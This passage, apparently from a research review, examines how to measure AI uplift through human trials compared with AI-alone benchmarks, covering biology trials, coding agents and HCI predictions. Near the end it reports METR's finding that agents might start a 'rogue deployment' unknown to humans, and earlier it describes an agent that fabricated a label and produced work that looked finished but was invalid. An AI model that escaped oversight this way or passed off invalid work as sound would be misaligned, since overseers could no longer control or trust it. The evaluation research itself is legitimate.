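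Stricter standards also make trials more expensive. With Active Site's baseline and a two-sided test at the guidelines' significance threshold of 0.005, a trial would need about 170 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. That is more than twice as many per arm as Active Site's trial had. The guidelines justify their caution with evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences show the same pattern in new data. But a threshold that few laboratories can afford to meet could lead to fewer trials, and evaluators would then rely even more on benchmarks.

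### The case for description

The Los Alamos team argues that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power at all, because volunteers differ too much in ability and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for significance tests to make sense. The team recommends that researchers instead define a specific threat, such as a lone amateur with little equipment, and record in detail how people work with the AI at each stage.

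The team's own pilot shows how useful this can be, because it produced details that a developer could act on without knowing the average uplift. On the first day, nine of the ten participants succeeded. Most of the failures came on the second day, when one of the four remaining people in the control group succeeded and three of the five with ChatGPT did. Everyone who reached the third day finished. The observers noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could use video and audio, kept telling people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but users said that its long answers slowed them down.

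But we can't tell from these observations how much the AI helped. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one person in the control group. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, the result would have been significant at the 5% level only if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so even the raw success rates don't measure what people could do on their own.

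Gray and Salzman made a similar distinction in 1998. They noted that a handful of users is often enough to find the worst faults in an interface, but that the researchers who established this had used much larger groups. Large trials can also keep detailed records. In Active Site's trial, the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed that the models had not produced a fivefold increase in success, and the notebooks and chat logs later showed that many participants had started DNA assembly with the wrong components.

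## Which HCI findings carry over to current AI models, and which do not

Even a well-run trial covers only the models and tasks its organisers chose, so evaluators have to rely partly on patterns from earlier research to judge a newer model. HCI studies of search engines, dictation and other software suggest six predictions, and there are now enough trials of AI models to check them.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence |
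|---|---|---|
| 1. Score gaps between models shrink in users' hands | Held | In ChatBench, GPT-4o's lead over Llama fell from 25 points alone to 9 with users |
| 2. Results vary more by user and task than by model | Held in part | In RealHumanEval, the effect on time ranged from −26% to +11% between kinds of task, a wider spread than between models |
| 3. Ratings do not track performance | Held | METR's developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19% |
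| 4. Checking costs can cancel accuracy gains | Held in part | In METR's first trial, reviewing AI output and waiting for it explain some of the slowdown but not all |
| 5. Small trials yield null results that say little | Held | Active Site's trial produced only nine complete successes, too few to tell a large benefit from harm |
| 6. Task gains fade on the way to workplace outcomes | Held in part | Danish chatbot users reported saving time but earned no more, while customer support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour |

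None of the six predictions failed outright, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody wrote them down in this form before the AI trials, and the fifth is a statistical fact that would hold for any tool.

The evidence on score gaps comes from 2024 chatbots and may not extend to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out many steps by themselves. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 reached a given result 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. A gap between the models therefore remained when people used them, but without the models' AI-alone scores on that task, we can't tell whether it narrowed.

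Differences between users seem to matter with agents. Dizon (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, studied 73 people managing a website's content, some of whom could choose between clicking through the menus and instructing an AI assistant. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, but this figure doesn't show how well they did. The kind of operation made no significant difference, so people didn't systematically keep the riskier changes for themselves. To settle the second prediction, researchers would have to vary user, task and model in one experiment.

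Companies still use ratings as evidence, and reviewers have begun to object. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

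The best counterexample on checking time comes from law. In Los Angeles courts, staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking each debt collection case in which the defendant never responded, although the average case file is 55 pages long. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that indicates whether each legal requirement is met and highlights the passage that supports its answer. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. The gains were largest where students would otherwise have had to search through many pages. In the break-even rule, the highlighted passages lower k, the time spent on every output, because reading a passage is much quicker than finding it, but coding agents rarely provide anything this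 easy to check.

Gupta and colleagues list earlier biology trials, including one with 15 teams (p = 0.64), one by OpenAI with 100 people that found at most mild uplift, and a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Trials this small would usually miss a moderate benefit, so three such results in a row are not strong evidence that models don't help.

Anthropic provides an example of the sixth prediction. In *When AI builds itself*, the company calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A team from METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80%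 of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The drop from eight times the code to perhaps twice the progress is the kind of fading the bottleneck formula predicts, although a doubling is a very large effect for a workplace outcome.

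### When the user hands over the whole task

A search engine or a dictation program can't finish anything without its user, so HCI researchers could assume that the user's skill would always limit the result. Agents break that assumption. The accounting formula for assisted performance was

T = c[u + (1 − u)h] + (1 − c)(1 − v)h

People who delegate a task and submit whatever comes back adopt right and wrong output alike, so u and v are both 1. Every term containing h, the user's own accuracy, then drops out, which leaves T = c. If the agent needs nothing from the user beyond the task itself, c is simply the AI-alone score, a. Uplift becomes

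T − h = a − h

With a = 0.80, delegating raises a novice's success rate from 10% to 80% and lowers an expert's from 90% to 80%. Because the user contributes nothing, the benchmark score accurately predicts what they will achieve, and there can be no synergy.

In most tasks, the agent needs some facts that only the user has. Let q be the probability that the user supplies them, and assume that the agent fails without them. The success rate with a user is then T = a·q, where a is the AI-alone score. An agent that scores 0.90 alone, and whose users supply the facts 70% of the time, will succeed in 63% of cases. The formal model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a similar adjustment, a weight for how much the assisted result depends on the user's own skill. The weight can be left out for fixing an isolated bug, but not for writing a paper, where a skilled user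 gives better instructions and revises the output more effectively.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed what happens when people delegate a task that the agent tends to get wrong. They gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists 30 minutes to complete a real hiring test for data scientists with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test asked them to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that, as the instructions pointed out, didn't record who had left. On its own, the agent invented a label for "left the company" from the same data it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label people who send few emails as having left, then find that sending few emails predicts leaving. The resulting model's apparent accuracy of over 90% is therefore meaningless.

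Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, so they completed less of the task. Participants who trusted the agent more were more satisfied and more confident, but their work was no better, so ratings were as poor a guide to the quality of the work as they had been with chatbots.

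Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, since 20 people are too few to confirm them. The time limit probably also encouraged delegation, because real applicants had several days. Still, the study shows that the short formula T = a leaves out the user's skill. A user who can't judge the agent's work loses little if the agent is usually right, but the user's skill matters as much as ever if the agent is usually wrong in a way that looks right.

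Two other studies of agents support this. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026), people and AI models took turns telling a code-writing system how to improve an image and choosing which version to keep. When people took 75% of the turns, the results scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than when only AI gave guidance. When people took half the turns, the gain was 0.48. When they took a quarter, it was 0.27, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the paper's conclusion that "even limited human involvement improves performance" is a little too strong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which an agent handled suitable customer chats and human staff could step in. Whether stepping in helped depended on how the agent had failed, when the person took over, and how much effort they then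 made, all of which a benchmark of the agent alone leaves out.

### Vague requests and missing facts

Older software couldn't ask users what they had left out. In the Oxford health trial, the chatbots could have asked but often didn't, which led to many missed diagnoses. If current models ask for the missing facts, q rises, which reduces one of the main causes of the gap between benchmark scores and user-study results.

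Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. In one set of tasks, a teammate holds the fact that decides the answer but doesn't realise that it matters, like the patient who forgets to mention that a headache came on suddenly. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve when it had all the facts. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded in 74% to 94% of these tasks. Cheaper models did far worse, with GPT-6 Luna at 20% and gpt-oss-120b at 9%. A company that offers the public a small model may therefore still have the problem that the Oxford team found.

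The teammate in these tests was a script with fixed lines that revealed the key fact once the model asked in the right way. Real people may not know the answer, or may get tired of questions. In another set of tasks, the teammate with the key fact became upset and withdrew, and the same five models succeeded in only 37% to 56% of tests. A trial with real users would be needed to show how much their results improve when a model asks questions.

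Models have also become better at working from vague requests, as Rodriguez and colleagues found for laboratory advice. This usually helps, but a model can handle missing information either by asking for it or by guessing. The agent in the hiring test guessed, and its result looked finished, so users could easily overlook the missing data even though the instructions had warned them about it.

### Findings that go out of date

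An experiment on dictation software could stay relevant for years, but AI models improve much faster. METR measures this progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a person would need for them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in the year or so that Active Site needed for its laboratory trial, and sixteenfold in the 16 months between the end of the Oxford team's data collection and publication. Margondai and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, but at that rate task length still more than triples in a year.

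If an old model helped people with a task, a better one probably will too. A null result is less likely to carry over, because a better model might help where the old one didn't. The biology studies that found no benefit therefore most need repeating with current models.

Progress is uneven, though. METR's update, which Newsroom America also describes, included both tasks that a computer can mark and tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trials of work that depends on such judgment may stay relevant for longer than trials of coding.

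### Does a low AI-alone score rule out uplift?

A model may be able to help people with a task that it can't do itself, though evaluators often reason otherwise. In the accounting formula, uplift can't be positive if c is zero. But c is the probability that the conversation produces a right answer, and the user takes part in the conversation, so c can be above zero even when the model would fail alone.

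A hypothetical task has five steps, all of which must succeed. The model gets each of the first four right 95% of the time but always fails the fifth. A person gets each of the first four right 60% of the time and the fifth 90% of the time. The model's AI-alone score is zero, and the person succeeds alone about 12% of the time. If the model does the first four steps and the person does the fifth, they succeed about 73% of the time.

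In *CentaurEval*, programmers working with an AI agent passed a larger share of tasks than either programmers or the agent alone. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) recruited 45 students and recent graduates who were experienced programmers, and had each of them do two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4. They passed 17 of 90 attempts (18.89%) without AI and 28 of 90 (31.11%) with it, a significant difference (p = 0.007). The agent alone passed 3 of 450 attempts (0.67%).

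The agent scored so low because Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard for models. They took basic programming problems and added obstacles such as vague requirements, diagrams and undocumented old code. They kept a problem only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its test versions and every other leading model at most 10%. The study shows that a score near zero can occur alongside substantial uplift, but not how often this happens in tasks that weren't selected for low scores.

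The scoring also hid much of what the agent could do. A solution counted only if it passed every test, but the agent's solutions passed 19% of the individual tests on average, compared with 34% for people alone and 50% for people with the agent. When a researcher fixed only the agent's procedural failures, without giving hints, it passed 30% of the tests, although the share of its solutions that passed every test rose only to 2.9%. An evaluator who looked at the partial scores would have been much less confident that the agent was useless.

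A low score on a whole task is thus weak evidence against uplift. The evidence is stronger if evaluators also score each step separately and the model still fails when given the steps it can't do. Even then, the result applies only to the model tested. Luo and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and note that later ones may solve some of these tasks alone.

### The average user and the most capable one

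Most trials report an average, which is what an employer needs when buying an AI tool for all its staff. Safety evaluators are concerned with individuals, because a single person who succeeds in making a weapon could cause a catastrophe, however many others fail. The people who try will not be typical volunteers. Some will be unusually good at getting answers out of a model and noticing its mistakes, and they may also be more persistent. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 5%, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts rises from about 10% to about 40%.

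An average can hide such people completely. In this invented trial, AI slightly distracts most participants but greatly helps a few who know how to use it:

| Participants | Share of each group | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 95% | 10% | 8% |
| Skilled AI users | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10.5% | 10.6% |

With 100 people in each group, the researchers would expect 10 or 11 successes in both and would report no effect, even though AI had tripled the skilled users' success rate. Analysing the skilled users separately wouldn't help much, because each group has only about five of them. A difference between one success and three could easily be chance, as it could in the Los Alamos pilot.

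To measure how much AI helps skilled users, researchers need to test people's skill with AI before the trial, recruit many who have it, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. They can't just pick out the most successful AI users afterwards, because some of them will have been lucky or would have succeeded without AI. Anthropic partly accounts for skilled users by reporting the best plan in its biology trials as well as the average. But with a dozen participants, the best plan may still be much worse than the best that a thousand determined users could produce.

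### Trials with people or tests of agents alone?

Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest case for human trials. They argue that whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon depends on what the person and the model can do together, so testing only the model would greatly underestimate the risk. They also argue that benchmarks influence what developers build. If developers compete only on what a model can do alone, they have little reason to make it better at asking good questions or teaching its users.

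The usual objection to human trials is that they are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share testing platforms and recruitment, as drug companies do when they hire specialist firms to find patients. They also suggest using simulated users to improve a model before real people test it, though they accept that simulations underrepresent the fatigue, emotion and variety of real users.

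In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose a cheaper way for organisations that already have people working with AI to test whether to keep the combination. It should beat both the people alone and the AI alone, but redoing every task both ways would cost too much. Instead, the organisation would run all three versions on a small pilot set of tasks and use the results to predict the missing ones for other tasks. It would then redo a random selection of those other tasks to correct the predictions, choosing more often where a prediction is uncertain or a rerun is cheap. If a task had a one in five chance of selection, its correction would count five times, so that the uneven selection doesn't skew the average. In six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone, so none of the combinations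 passed the test. The method can't help decide whether to release a dangerous model, because it starts from work that people are already doing with the AI.

One argument for relying more on tests of agents alone is how much people now use agents. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The more people delegate, the closer T gets to a, and the less a trial with users adds to a test without them. Another argument is that some risks don't involve a user, so a trial of human uplift can't measure them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

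Tests of agents also have problems. METR's headline figure gives the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and Margondai and colleagues note that the tasks it completes reliably are much shorter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Automatic marking works best where success is easy to define, and Ma's participants showed how easily an agent can produce work that looks finished but isn't valid.

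Whether to test a model alone or with people depends on how much of the task a person can hand over to it. An agent might carry out nearly all of an attack on a computer network, so a high score by the agent alone is already a reason for concern, and waiting for a trial with novices would waste time. In a biology laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells, and more than half of the Active Site participants who started DNA assembly with a workable plan failed at the bench. For that kind of work, testing the model alone can show whether its advice is right, but evaluators need a laboratory trial to find out how often people succeed with it.
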